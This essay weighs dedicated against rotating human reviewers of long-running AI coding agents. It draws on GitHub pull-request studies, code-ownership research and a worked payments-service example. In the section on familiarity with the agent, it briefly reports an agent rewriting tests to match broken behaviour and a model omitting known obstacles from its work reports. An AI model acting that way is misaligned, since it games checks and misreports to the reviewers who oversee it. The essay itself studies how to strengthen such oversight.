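# Dedicated or rotating human reviewers for long-running AI agent projects

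## The choice between keeping and changing reviewers

When an AI agent works on one project for months, a person usually checks its output at intervals, and whoever runs the project has to decide whether to keep the same reviewer. A dedicated reviewer stays for the whole project, while rotating reviewers replace one another at set intervals or at every review. Audit firms, public inspectorates and software teams faced this choice before AI agents existed. Reviewers who stay come to know the work but also become involved in it, so it is hard for one person to have both that knowledge and a newcomer's detachment.

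An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. It submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it is added to the main code. The reviewer reads the change, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Reviewers look for bugs, but they also ask, as *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes it, whether a change belongs in the project at all, whether it breaks with past design decisions, how much upkeep it will cause later and whether the evidence for it is good enough. They can answer very little of this from the changed lines alone.

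### A payments service over 50 weeks

Suppose an online retailer has an agent maintain its payments service for 50 weeks. The service charges customers' cards, pays out refunds and records both. The agent repairs faults, updates the software and adds a payment method when the business wants one. Every Friday a person reviews the week's pull requests. The retailer could have one dedicated reviewer do all 50 reviews, or it could change reviewers every ten weeks, so that five people do ten each.

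In week 9, the agent makes the shop's checkout resend a charge request for up to three days if it receives no reply. The first request may have gone through with only the reply lost, so each retry carries the same reference number as the original, and the payments service ignores requests with a number it has already charged. It keeps those numbers for seven days. The reviewer approves because this is longer than the three days of retries. In week 31, while clearing out the database, the agent proposes deleting the numbers after one day. The change is four lines long and passes every test, since no test runs for more than a minute. A reviewer who remembers week 9 can see that some customers would pay twice, but to one who joined in week 30 the change looks like sensible housekeeping.

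Keeping the same reviewer can also let errors through on this project. In week 6, the reviewer approved a routine that converts foreign refunds at the exchange rate on the day of the refund, although the retailer had promised customers the rate on the day of purchase. Later changes touched the routine, and the same reviewer missed the error each time. In week 31, a new reviewer read the routine to learn how refunds work and asked why the rate was wrong.

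These two faults illustrate the main terms. Context cost is the hours a reviewer spends learning a project before being able to judge changes to it. Tenure is how long, or for how many reviews in a row, the same person has reviewed the same project. The dedicated reviewer's tenure reaches 50 reviews by the end, while no reviewer's tenure exceeds ten under the ten-week rotation. The fresh-look benefit is the extra problems that reviewers find because they are new to the work. It excludes problems found only because a second person looked, since a colleague with equally long tenure might find those too. In the example, rotation makes the retailer bear the context cost five times instead of once, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many hours the learning takes and how much harm a missed fault does.

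### Why longer tasks leave more to learn

Context cost depends partly on how much an agent does between human reviews, and that amount has been growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure. For recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon is now about a human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

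That figure comes from test tasks with checkable answers, and daily work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and gets 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. That bar is stricter than METR's, but Naam finds that even projections of METR's measure at the same 80% are more than thirty times longer. A reviewer's Friday batch may therefore hold as much work as a person would do in a week or more, and a good part of it may be wrong.

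The 50-week payments project is also a series of short tasks, each building on the agent's earlier work, so by week 31 the reviewer is judging changes to code largely written by the agent. This makes it harder for a new reviewer to get context than it would be on a human team, where a newcomer can ask the author why the reference numbers are kept for seven days. An agent reasons about such choices as it works, but the software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that teams usually discard this reasoning once the change is made, so the reviewer has to reconstruct an intent that nobody wrote down. Unless someone kept a record, the reviewer who approved the rule in week 9 may be the only person who knows the reason for it.

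Osmani regards this as a tooling problem that can be fixed by having the agent state what it was trying to do and what it ruled out, which the team then keeps as a log attached to the pull request. If such logs work well, dedicated reviewers would lose much of their advantage, because a newcomer could read in an hour what now takes weeks to pick up. But a log helps only a reader who knows to look for it, and nothing in the four lines of week 31 refers to week 9.

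### Three kinds of familiarity

A reviewer who stays on the payments service becomes familiar with the project, the agent, and their own past approvals. Much of the disagreement about rotation arises because people tend to treat these three kinds of familiarity as one.

A reviewer who spends time learning the project comes to know where the refund code is, why the numbers are kept for seven days, and what the retailer has promised its customers. This familiarity with the project is nearly all beneficial, but it goes out of date as the agent rewrites the code, so even a dedicated reviewer has to spend a little time each week catching up.

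Familiarity with the agent means knowing how it tends to fail and how far to trust its account of its own work. Osmani describes one such failure, in which an agent changes how the software behaves and then rewrites the test to match the new, broken behaviour. A reviewer who has caught this twice will read the tests first. An engineer who has supervised the same agent on another project brings this knowledge on the first day. But it can become outdated as soon as the supplier replaces the underlying model. OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A reviewer who had spent half a year learning to rely on the older model's reports would trust the new model's reports too much.

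Most of the trouble comes from reviewers' familiarity with their own past approvals. By week 31, the dedicated reviewer has already approved the refund routine. Questioning it means reopening that decision, and perhaps explaining to the finance department why refunds have been wrong for five months. This can affect even an honest reviewer, because having already judged the routine sound is a fairly good reason to spend limited time on something else, and that choice will usually be right.

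Knowing the project, knowing the agent and having approved its earlier work do not always go together. A developer who built the payments service before the agent took over knows the project well but has approved none of the agent's work. An engineer from another team may know the agent's habits but nothing about refunds. A retailer that wants a fresh look therefore does not have to bring in a complete stranger. A study that finds "new" reviewers better or worse is informative only if it is clear what they were new to.

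### The case for a dedicated reviewer

Keeping the same reviewers saves hours, but the stronger argument for it is probably that they miss fewer faults. A newcomer with a queue of changes to review may need days to learn the payments service first. Under a deadline, many will instead approve changes they don't fully understand. Their timesheets then show no time spent learning, but they miss faults, and the problem recurs after every handover.

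The faults missed in this way are also the kind that long projects produce. Each change is right by itself but wrong in combination with another that somebody approved months earlier. Tests often miss these faults, as in week 31, because nobody thought to test the combination. The same goes for slow decay in the code's structure. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, recalls that in ordinary team review, by the time someone noticed a structural problem, three more features had already been built on top of it. A reviewer who saw the code in week 5 can compare it with the code in week 31.

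Changing reviewers can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. Osmani's rule is that whoever merges a change owns it, since nobody can hold a model to account. For a payments path, he asks for "a human who owns that system" in addition to tests, two different AI reviewers and a security check. If one person approved both the rule of week 9 and the deletion of week 31, that person answers for the double charges. If two people approved them, each can truthfully say that their change was fine when they saw it, and nobody approved the combination.

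This case depends on the dedicated reviewer remembering the first change twenty-two weeks later, after reading hundreds of others, and human memory is not that good. Tenure gives a reviewer a better chance of remembering and a sense of which parts of the code to be suspicious of.

### The case for rotating reviewers

A reviewer who misses a fault once is likely to miss it again for the same reason. Suppose any competent person who reads the refund routine has a 70% chance of noticing the wrong exchange rate. If five people read it independently, the chance that all of them miss the error is 0.3^5, or about one in 400. If one person reads it five times, and whatever makes them miss the error once makes them miss it every time, the chance is still 30%. So 50 reviews by the same person may provide far fewer than 50 independent chances to catch a fault. One in 400 is too optimistic for real reviewers,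 because they share training and assumptions. Newcomers also catch old faults only if they read the old code, but they have to read it to learn the project, while a dedicated reviewer usually has no reason to go back to it.

Osmani reports a trial in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on the same 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four. This undercuts the idea that one good reviewer sees most of what there is to see, although these reviewers were programs and a flagged place is not always a real fault. The result supports having two different reviewers work side by side at least as much as it supports replacing one with another.

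Long tenure might make matters worse in several ways:

- The reviewer checks less thoroughly on later visits than on the first (diminishing attention).
- The reviewer reads what ought to be on the page instead of what is there.
- A run of good work leads the reviewer to expect more of it.
- Reporting an old fault means admitting to a wrong approval.
- The reviewer comes to share the assumptions of the party under review, or grows fond of its people.
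- The party under review improves what its usual reviewer checks and neglects the rest (targeted compliance).

Beck writes that traditional review depends on "another human with context and available attention". Advocates of rotation would say that keeping the same reviewer ensures context but doesn't ensure that the reviewer will pay attention.

The other half of their argument is independence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research by Duma and colleagues, according to which people who look after an agent's pull requests often steer the agent more than they independently review the code. After 30 weeks of steering, the dedicated reviewer of the payments service is close to being its co-author, which a newcomer is not. But rotation restores only the independence that a reviewer has lost over time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they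 be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic this year to study how fast its research was moving, and that critics doubted METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sending four other researchers would not have changed METR's need for that cooperation. Likewise, a new reviewer whose manager needs the payments work finished by Friday is under pressure from the first week.

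Finally, a dedicated reviewer can fall ill or resign. If that happens in week 40, the retailer still has to teach a new reviewer the project, at a bad moment and with nobody left to explain the code. The loss may affect several projects at once, since by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously, according to company figures in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Rotation spreads the knowledge before anyone leaves. Two mixed arrangements aim to do the same with less effort. In alternation, two or more reviewers take turns, so that none reviews the same project twice in a row. In shadowing, an incoming reviewer works beside the outgoing one before taking over.

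### Why the evidence comes from other fields

Agents that can maintain a codebase for most of a year are so new that no body of research compares dedicated and rotating reviewers on 50-week projects. Research on agents' pull requests is growing quickly, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) surveys studies of whether reviewers accept the changes, why changes fail, how large they are, how much friction they cause and what reviewers write about them. None of these studies measures the reviewer's tenure. There are, however, decades of records of both familiar and new auditors and inspectors checking the same client or kitchen, and psychologists have tested in the laboratory how well people proofread a text they already know.

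Such a case is relevant to the payments service only if it meets three conditions. It must compare reviewers who differ in their time on that project, not just in experience, since a newcomer to the retailer's code may have 20 years in payments. The way reviewers are assigned must not bias the result. If managers leave their best people on the hardest projects, long tenure will look harmful whatever its actual effect. And the count of problems needs an outside check, because a new reviewer who records twice as many may be finding more faults or may only be fussier about trivial ones.

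Two further differences affect how far a result from another field applies to agent projects. The first is how much a new reviewer has to learn. An inspector can understand an unfamiliar restaurant kitchen in a single visit, but a reviewer may need weeks to understand a payments service. Newcomers may therefore do well in some fields only because there is little to learn. The second is how the party under review behaves. A restaurant owner can learn an inspector's habits and clean accordingly. An agent does not grow fond of its reviewer, but if it keeps notes from week to week, after 30 weeks with one reviewer it will have a record of that person's comments and could adapt to them in a similar way.

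## Code written by AI agents and what reviewers need to know about the project

The evidence closest to the payments service comes from GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. Agents open pull requests there and people respond in public, so researchers can count who commented, how often and about what. Many researchers use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by agents such as OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin. These records cover separate changes in thousands of projects, often by agents older than today's, but the comments show what reviewers had to know to write them.

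### How often people review agents' work

Most agent pull requests on GitHub show no sign of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them from projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and a person took part in reviewing 15.9%.

The last figure is probably too low. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) started from the same 33,596 pull requests, removed bot comments and found feedback on 7,408, or 22%. They used three AIDev tables, which hold general discussion, formal reviews and comments on particular lines of code. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in the discussion table, so their count seems to leave out the other two. Even the 22% figure leaves out pull requests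 that someone read and merged without commenting.

In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in the agents' about as often as in the human-written ones (30.1% and 30.8%). But among pull requests that received any review, people reviewed only 8% of the agents' without AI help, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

The amount of visible human review also varies widely by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual check of 364 merged agent pull requests, which found human feedback or a reviewer's own edits in 15.4%. This was 29 of 49 for Copilot and one of 167 for Codex. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, the median Codex pull request was open for about a minute, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. A minute is too short to review a payments change, although developers usually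 open Codex pull requests from their own accounts and may have read the code beforehand.

A reviewer's tenure can therefore overstate how well they know the project. If the payments reviewer reads one pull request in five and merges the others after a glance, they will have learned much less than 50 weeks on the staff list would suggest. They still have the drawbacks of having approved everything, but lack the knowledge that was supposed to make up for them.

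### The source of the 11.8% figure

Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which studied 278,790 review conversations collected from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites this figure, which looks like a direct measure of the extra work.

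More than half of those conversations began with a comment by an AI reviewer and are excluded from the comparison. The 11.8% comes from comparing 116,874 conversations in which a person reviewed human-written code with 6,519 in which a person reviewed an agent's code. Each conversation is a thread of comments on one block of changed lines, and its length is the number of comments. Threads on human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or roughly one additional comment for every five threads. The difference is small, and it doesn't measure how many more hours a review takes. The two averages also come from different pull requests, so the agents may have had harder or easier work.

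Some of the extra comments are unrelated to the project. In one thread of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one but couldn't, and the reviewer eventually told it to mention such limits before making offers. To avoid this exchange, the reviewer would have needed to know the agent better rather than the code.

The content of people's comments changed more than the amount they wrote. Zhong and colleagues classified the opening comment of each thread using a language model whose labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 383. Questions about context, reasons or intent, such as why a change removed a certain test credential, made up 31% of these comments on human-written code but only 17% on agents' code. Bare suggestions, which neither ask a question nor point out a weakness, rose from 11.7% of comments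 on human-written code to 32.6% on agents' code.

Reviewers may ask agents fewer questions because they expect poor answers, or because they gave the agent its task and already know why the change exists. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) has a similar imbalance in its list of developers' interventions. In six of them, developers flag unfinished or misunderstood work, and in only one do they ask the agent to explain a decision. If agents do answer poorly, a new reviewer will find it harder to learn the project's context. If the earlier reviewers set the tasks, the new reviewer can at least ask them for the reasons.

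### Comments that need knowledge of the project

A competent programmer can write many review comments from the changed lines alone. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises work by Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent pull requests into 12 themes. The most common theme was whether the code worked correctly, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. A reviewer who joined the project yesterday could notice a crash or a missing test.

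Developers also step in to give help that a newcomer would find harder to provide. Khelifi and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Farrag describes, compared closed agent and human pull requests from projects that had both, and sorted the interventions by purpose. People intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the humans', but when they did, they mostly gave guidance, which included enforcing the project's conventions and explaining its particular circumstances. Farrag also cites a study of pull requests made with Claude Code, where most of the rejections that came with a reason concerned the project's context.

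Conventions are probably the easiest part of this knowledge to hand over. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes the easily overlooked effort developers spend repeatedly guiding agents towards conventions they could have specified at the start, and recommends putting these in the agent's instructions. A new reviewer can read the same instructions. For example, if a payments team writes down that all amounts are in whole cents, each new reviewer can look up the rule. If a dedicated reviewer just remembers it and keeps correcting the agent, the team depends on that reviewer unnecessarily.

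Learning what code already exists takes longer. To measure how often reviewers draw on this knowledge, Farrag wrote a program that found the names of files and functions in review comments and looked them up in the project as it stood before the change. The program counted comments that named existing code the pull request had not touched. In one project, a reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in another file, and the reviewer had to know it was there.

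Of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 projects, 6.5% named existing code in this way. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the 6.5%. The program missed about 40% of the references, and about 20% of those it reported were wrong. Correcting for both errors would raise the share to about 9%, though the correction rests on a small sample.

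These comments are more common in larger projects. With each tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment named outside code rose by 35% (95% interval: 15% to 59%). At that rate, if the payments service grew from 200 files to 2,000, a 6% share of such comments would become about 8%. Most of the rise came between small and mid-sized projects, and Farrag could not tell whether it continued above roughly 3,000 files. The pattern was nearly identical on human-written pull requests, so reviewers seem to need this knowledge because the project is large, not because an agent wrote the change. However, Farrag compared projects of different sizes, and a single project may not follow the same curve as it grows.

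Reasons for past decisions are the hardest to count. In week 31 of the payments example, the useful comment would have been that the checkout retries for three days. That comment doesn't have to name a file or function, so Farrag's program could miss it. The promise about refund rates may not be in the code. A reviewer could link the new pull request to the old one, and *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) describes such links as vital for context and for tracing where a change came from. But somebody has to make the link in week 9, before anyone knows it will matter.

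In Zhong and colleagues' study, the category closest to project knowledge is "knowledge transfer", where a reviewer explains a convention or points to an example to follow. The category also includes general good practice, and it made up only 4% to 6% of human reviewers' comments. Yet developers adopted 75.8% of the code suggestions in these comments, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions overall and 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions. AI reviewers made too few suggestions of this type for the researchers to calculate a rate. Most of these threads concerned human-written code, and adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was right, but judging by these figures, AI reviewers seem to be a poor substitute for a colleague who knows the project.

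Agents seem to do worse on work that requires more background. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects and found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally led to a merge more often than tasks requiring a broad understanding of the project. They also compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones and found that the agents' were about equally or less likely to introduce bugs. This is reassuring about the merged changes, but it may be partly because people gave the agents easier work. A retailer that leaves its whole payments service to an agent can't give it only the easy parts.

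### What reviewers want before they approve

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* is a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They did not reject agents' pull requests on principle, but their willingness to review one depended on whether it was limited in scope, included a reason grounded in the project, came with evidence beyond the automated tests, and had someone who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work instead, which the paper calls "reviewability debt".

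If reviewers rotate, each new reviewer would have to rediscover some of the reasons behind the code, unless the outgoing reviewer had added those missing from the pull requests.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the same researchers (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked practitioners to compare agents' pull requests directly with human ones. The paper also reports on 239 people from 31 countries, very probably the same respondents. About 61% said they required more evidence for an agent's change. If something remained uncertain, 43.9% would block an agent's change, while 19.4% would block a person's. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% when an agent wrote the code, twice as many as when a person did.

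Their answers also suggest that reviewers of agents' code must bring more of the context themselves. Respondents gave less weight to the author's track record and familiarity with that part of the code, which an agent mostly can't offer. For agents' code, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. To reason through the critical cases on the payments service, a reviewer has to know that a lost reply followed by a retry is one of them.

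People may be less strict at work than in a questionnaire. Most agent pull requests on GitHub have no human comment, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers demanding more evidence. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Telling them that an AI had written the revision had no detectable effect on their decisions, but making the code more complex led them to accept more of the incorrect revisions. Complexity is not the same as unfamiliarity, but the result makes it plausible that a newcomer who can't follow a change will accept it.

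### Steering the agent and judging its work

Duma and colleagues' own numbers don't fully support the claim that people often steer agents more than they review the code. Of 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests, 28% were instructions to an agent and 7% were commands to other automatic tools. The study classed the remaining 65% as human review. Steering does seem typical of work with agents. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, instructions to agents made up 26% of people's comments on agents' work and under 2% on human-written work.

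It doesn't show the opposite either. The researchers sorted comments with rules that looked for an agent's name together with a command such as "fix" or "rebase". They counted every other comment as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). An instruction that left out the agent's name would also have counted as human review. The rules agreed with a manual check on 96.5% of 800 comments, but the human review category is much wider than independent judgement.

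Data on who edits the code provides stronger evidence that reviewers lose independence. A developer who corrects an agent's code and then approves the result is partly approving their own work. According to *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), the same person both reviewed and modified the agent's contribution in 19,488 pull requests, or 78.9% of those examined. In total, 88.7% involved only one human. Large projects involved several people more often, but even there, having a single person was most common.

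Suppose the payments reviewer had told the agent in week 6 to convert refunds at the day's exchange rate. When the reviewer compared the code with that instruction on Friday, the two would match. Checking more carefully against the instruction would not help, because the instruction itself would be wrong. Someone who had not given the instruction would be more likely to compare the code with what the retailer had promised its customers.

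This problem grows with tenure, but it can start early. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* describes one pull request that a developer merged only after six more exchanges with the agent, mostly about colours and layout. By then the developer had designed a good part of the result. A rotating reviewer who works like this is a co-author by the end of the first week, so rotation brings a fresh judgement mainly of the code written before they arrived.

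A retailer that mainly wants independent review could have one person instruct the agent and another approve its changes. The approver could stay for all 50 weeks and learn the project without writing instructions. They would still be reluctant to reopen their own approvals, and the retailer would have to pay for two people to learn the service. But this would address the problem of reviewers steering the agent more directly than replacing the reviewer every ten weeks with another who also steers it.

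### No direct comparison of familiar and new reviewers

None of these studies compares reviews of the same agent's work by a reviewer who has stayed on the project and one who is new to it, so they can't show how much a fresh look helps on an agent project, if at all.

The closest evidence comes from Farrag's study, which compares comments from insiders (a project's owners, members and collaborators) with comments from everyone else. Farrag expected insiders to name existing code more often because they should know more of it, but they did not. On agents' pull requests, insiders' odds of naming existing code were 0.89 times those of other reviewers, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.17. On human-written pull requests, there was no difference.

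This result is a reason not to treat membership of a project as evidence of knowing it, but it does little to weaken the case for a dedicated reviewer, whose main advantage is supposed to be that knowledge. An insider may have joined last week, and an outsider may have used the software for years. Outsiders also choose where to comment, and are likely to choose the parts they know. The measure counts names, so a reviewer who stopped a disastrous change without mentioning a file would score zero.

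Two other studies measured outcomes that a reviewer's familiarity might have affected. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time between the first and last agent pull requests in each project into four equal periods and found that merge rates stayed fairly stable across them. If reviewers had steadily become more trusting, merge rates should have risen. However, the tasks, the agents and perhaps the reviewers were also changing, which could have offset the effect of growing trust.

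Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, could predict well whether a project would accept a pull request from what was visible when it was opened. They were much less successful at predicting the number of comments and the time until merging, which they suspect depend on who is available and how the team works. Their model had no information about the reviewer, so it can't show whether familiarity with the project would have explained some of the remaining differences. The results do suggest that a retailer can't estimate its review hours from the size and description of the agent's changes alone.

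Some of the data for a proper comparison already exist. Zhong and colleagues recorded who wrote each comment and when, so a researcher could count how many earlier pull requests each commenter had reviewed in the same project. Finding out what the reviewers missed would take longer, because someone would have to trace later faults back to the changes that caused them. People on GitHub also choose what to review, which could bias the comparison. A company running several agents could avoid this by randomly choosing which projects change reviewers and having an outside engineer check a sample of the approved changes from every project.

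## Code ownership and reviewer familiarity in software teams

Long before agents wrote code, software companies recorded who changed each file, who reviewed the change and which files later needed repairs. Researchers have used these records to study whether code with one main author has fewer faults, and whether reviewers comment more usefully on files they already know. The authorship studies are about code ownership, the degree to which one developer is responsible for a piece of software or has written most of it. They are relevant to the payments service because people expect code owners, like dedicated reviewers, to help by remembering why the code looks the way it does.

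### Ownership and failures in Windows

Most later work builds on or disputes *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), a Microsoft study in which Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared code ownership with failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary (a compiled file such as a .dll or an .exe), they counted the changes each developer had made since the previous release. Developers who made less than 5% of the changes were classed as minor contributors, and the rest as major ones. Thresholds between 2% and 10% gave similar results. They defined a binary's "ownership" as the share of changes made by its most active developer.

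If one developer made 120 of a binary's 200 changes, another made 60 and five others made four each, the binary would have 60% ownership, two major contributors and five minor ones.

Greg Wilson (2011) reprints the main results, which are rank correlations, in a review also titled *Don't Touch My Code!*. A value of 1 means binaries with more of whatever was measured always had more failures, −1 means they always had fewer, and 0 means there was no pattern.

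| Measure for each binary | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Number of all contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Number of major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Share of the most active developer | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
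| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, and the relationship was very strong except after the release of Windows 7, when many binaries had no reported failures yet. Size could explain some of this, since a large binary has more room for faults and needs more people. Bird and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models of failures using standard measures such as size and complexity, with and without the ownership measures. With the standard measures accounted for, binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures, in both versions of Windows and both before and after release.

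The table gives less support to having a single strong owner. The most active developer's share of contributions correlated less strongly with failures than code size did. The number of minor contributors correlated with failures only slightly more strongly than the total number of contributors, so the raw correlations can't separate the effect of having many contributors who barely know the code from the effect of having many contributors of any kind. The study is better evidence against having many occasional contributors than for having one dominant author.

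According to the summary in *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023), Bird and colleagues found that these minor contributors to one component were often major contributors to another component linked to it. They had experience with Windows but knew little about the component they were changing. A newly arrived reviewer with 20 years in payments may likewise know the field well but not the project. Bird and colleagues recommended that minor contributors discuss a change beforehand with someone experienced in that binary, and that reviewers examine the result more closely. They did not test whether either step reduced failures.

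### Why the replications disagree

The result may not hold everywhere. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), a report by the same team from the year before, compared Vista with two open-source programs, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser. Ownership was most strongly related to failures in Vista, less so in Eclipse and least in Firefox. The researchers suggested that in projects run more like open source, the size of the team matters more than how the work is divided.

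Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014), repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects. They calculated the measures for single files and for packages (groups of related files), using both the latest release and the project's whole history. Even in the most favourable setting, fewer than half of the projects had a correlation above 0.5 between ownership and faults. Package size was usually a better guide to faults than ownership. They concluded that the Windows result does not generalise to open source, and that no relationship remains among modules of similar size.

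That last conclusion is stronger than their figures support. For packages measured over the whole history, a modest correlation between minor contributors and faults (0.24 to 0.41) remained in five of the seven projects after they controlled for size. The Equinox project gave a more worrying result, which a manager could have used to argue for or against strong ownership. Its packages with a more dominant author had more faults when measured by changes since the last release (a correlation of 0.60), but fewer when measured over the whole history (−0.49).

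Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka returned to the question at Microsoft and found a clearer relationship in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015). They examined six releases of four products: Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They also worked with files and directories, but they raised the threshold so that anyone with less than half of a file's changes was a minor contributor. The old 5% threshold makes little sense for a single file, because in a file with fewer than 20 changes, even one change is more than 5% of the total, so nobody can be a minor contributor. Foucault and colleagues had kept the 5% threshold, which may be one reason they found so little at file level.

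With the new threshold, files with more minor contributors had more bug fixes in every release, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.50. For directories, bug fixes correlated with the percentage of minor contributors at 0.51 to 0.69. Files in which nobody had made half of the changes averaged six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out when they measured ownership. Otherwise, a faulty file might have looked weakly owned only because several people had repaired it. They did not adjust the file results for length, though, so long files may account for part of the sixfold difference. A model that used only the number of edits predicted faults far worse than the ownership measures did, so how often files were edited is unlikely to fully explain the link between ownership and bugs.

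Foucault, Teyton and colleagues returned to open source with better data in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (2015). They chose seven projects in six programming languages and identified bug fixes by reading the changes themselves, because automatic methods misidentify many of them. This time ownership was related to bugs in all seven projects, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.80 for the number of minor contributors. But that number was itself closely correlated with the total number of developers, at 0.90 or higher. Once a model included the number of developers, the lines of code and the number of changes, the main author's share added almost nothing in five of the seven projects.

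The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find more faults where more people have made small changes. They differ on whether ownership helps a manager predict faults once code size and the number of contributors are known, perhaps because the projects recruit people differently. In Windows, most developers were major contributors to at least one binary. In the 2015 open-source projects, between 50% and 79% of developers were minor contributors everywhere they worked, and many of them fixed one bug and left. When nearly everyone is a minor contributor, counting minor contributors gives almost the same number as counting all contributors. A company's team around an agent is more like the Windows case, since its reviewers are employees with other code to look after.

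Newer work has not settled the matter. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) combines a literature review with a replication on nine projects at the software company Brightsquid. In those projects, the number of minor contributors was only weakly related to bugs, while the main author's share and the total number of contributors were strongly related. *Code Ownership* (2024) lists further contradictions and suggests they may arise because some researchers count changes and others count lines. According to Foucault's 2015 paper, Rahman and Devanbu counted lines and found that the code involved in bugs was strongly associated with a single developer's work. An advocate of rotation would have predicted this, since nobody else had worked on those lines.

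### What the correlations leave out

None of these researchers assigned owners at random, so code may attract many contributors and have many faults for the same reason. For example, refunds, subscriptions and fraud checks all depend on the part of a payments service that charges cards, so several teams need to change it. That code is also difficult, and would have more faults than the help pages whoever owned it. Greiler and colleagues cite a study of Linux in which files changed by more than nine developers carried 16 times the risk of a security fault, but this doesn't mean that the additional developers introduced the faults. If managers gave such a file to one owner, the code would still be difficult.

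Ownership figures also don't show what people have agreed among themselves. Greiler and colleagues interviewed six engineers from the Office team, which discourages strong ownership. Its engineers work on many files, but an expert in the area always hears about a change and approves it. The engineers worried about files that, to their surprise, several groups had been editing at once, but not about files they shared on purpose. Some files lacked a main author only because one person was handing them over to another, which would happen at every change of developer under a rotation.

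Based on the interviews, Greiler and colleagues distinguished collective ownership, in which a group shares the code and its responsibilities are clear, from non-ownership, in which several people make changes and nobody is responsible for the whole. Both can produce the same ownership metrics. The researchers recommended naming an owner for any file without a clear one. They said the owner need not write all or even most of the changes, as long as they know about each one, for example by reviewing it. On this view, a reviewer can own code they have never written, which is the only kind of ownership available to someone who checks an agent's work.

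### Reviewers who already know the file

The largest study of whether familiar reviewers do better is also from Microsoft. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven developers to rate 145 comments they had received on their code. The developers mostly found comments useful if they pointed out a fault, but not if they praised the code or asked a question just to understand it. The researchers then sorted another 844 comments by hand and trained a program to recognise the useful ones. The program relied mainly on whether the code's author had afterwards changed the code within one line of the comment. In tests it misclassified about one comment in six.

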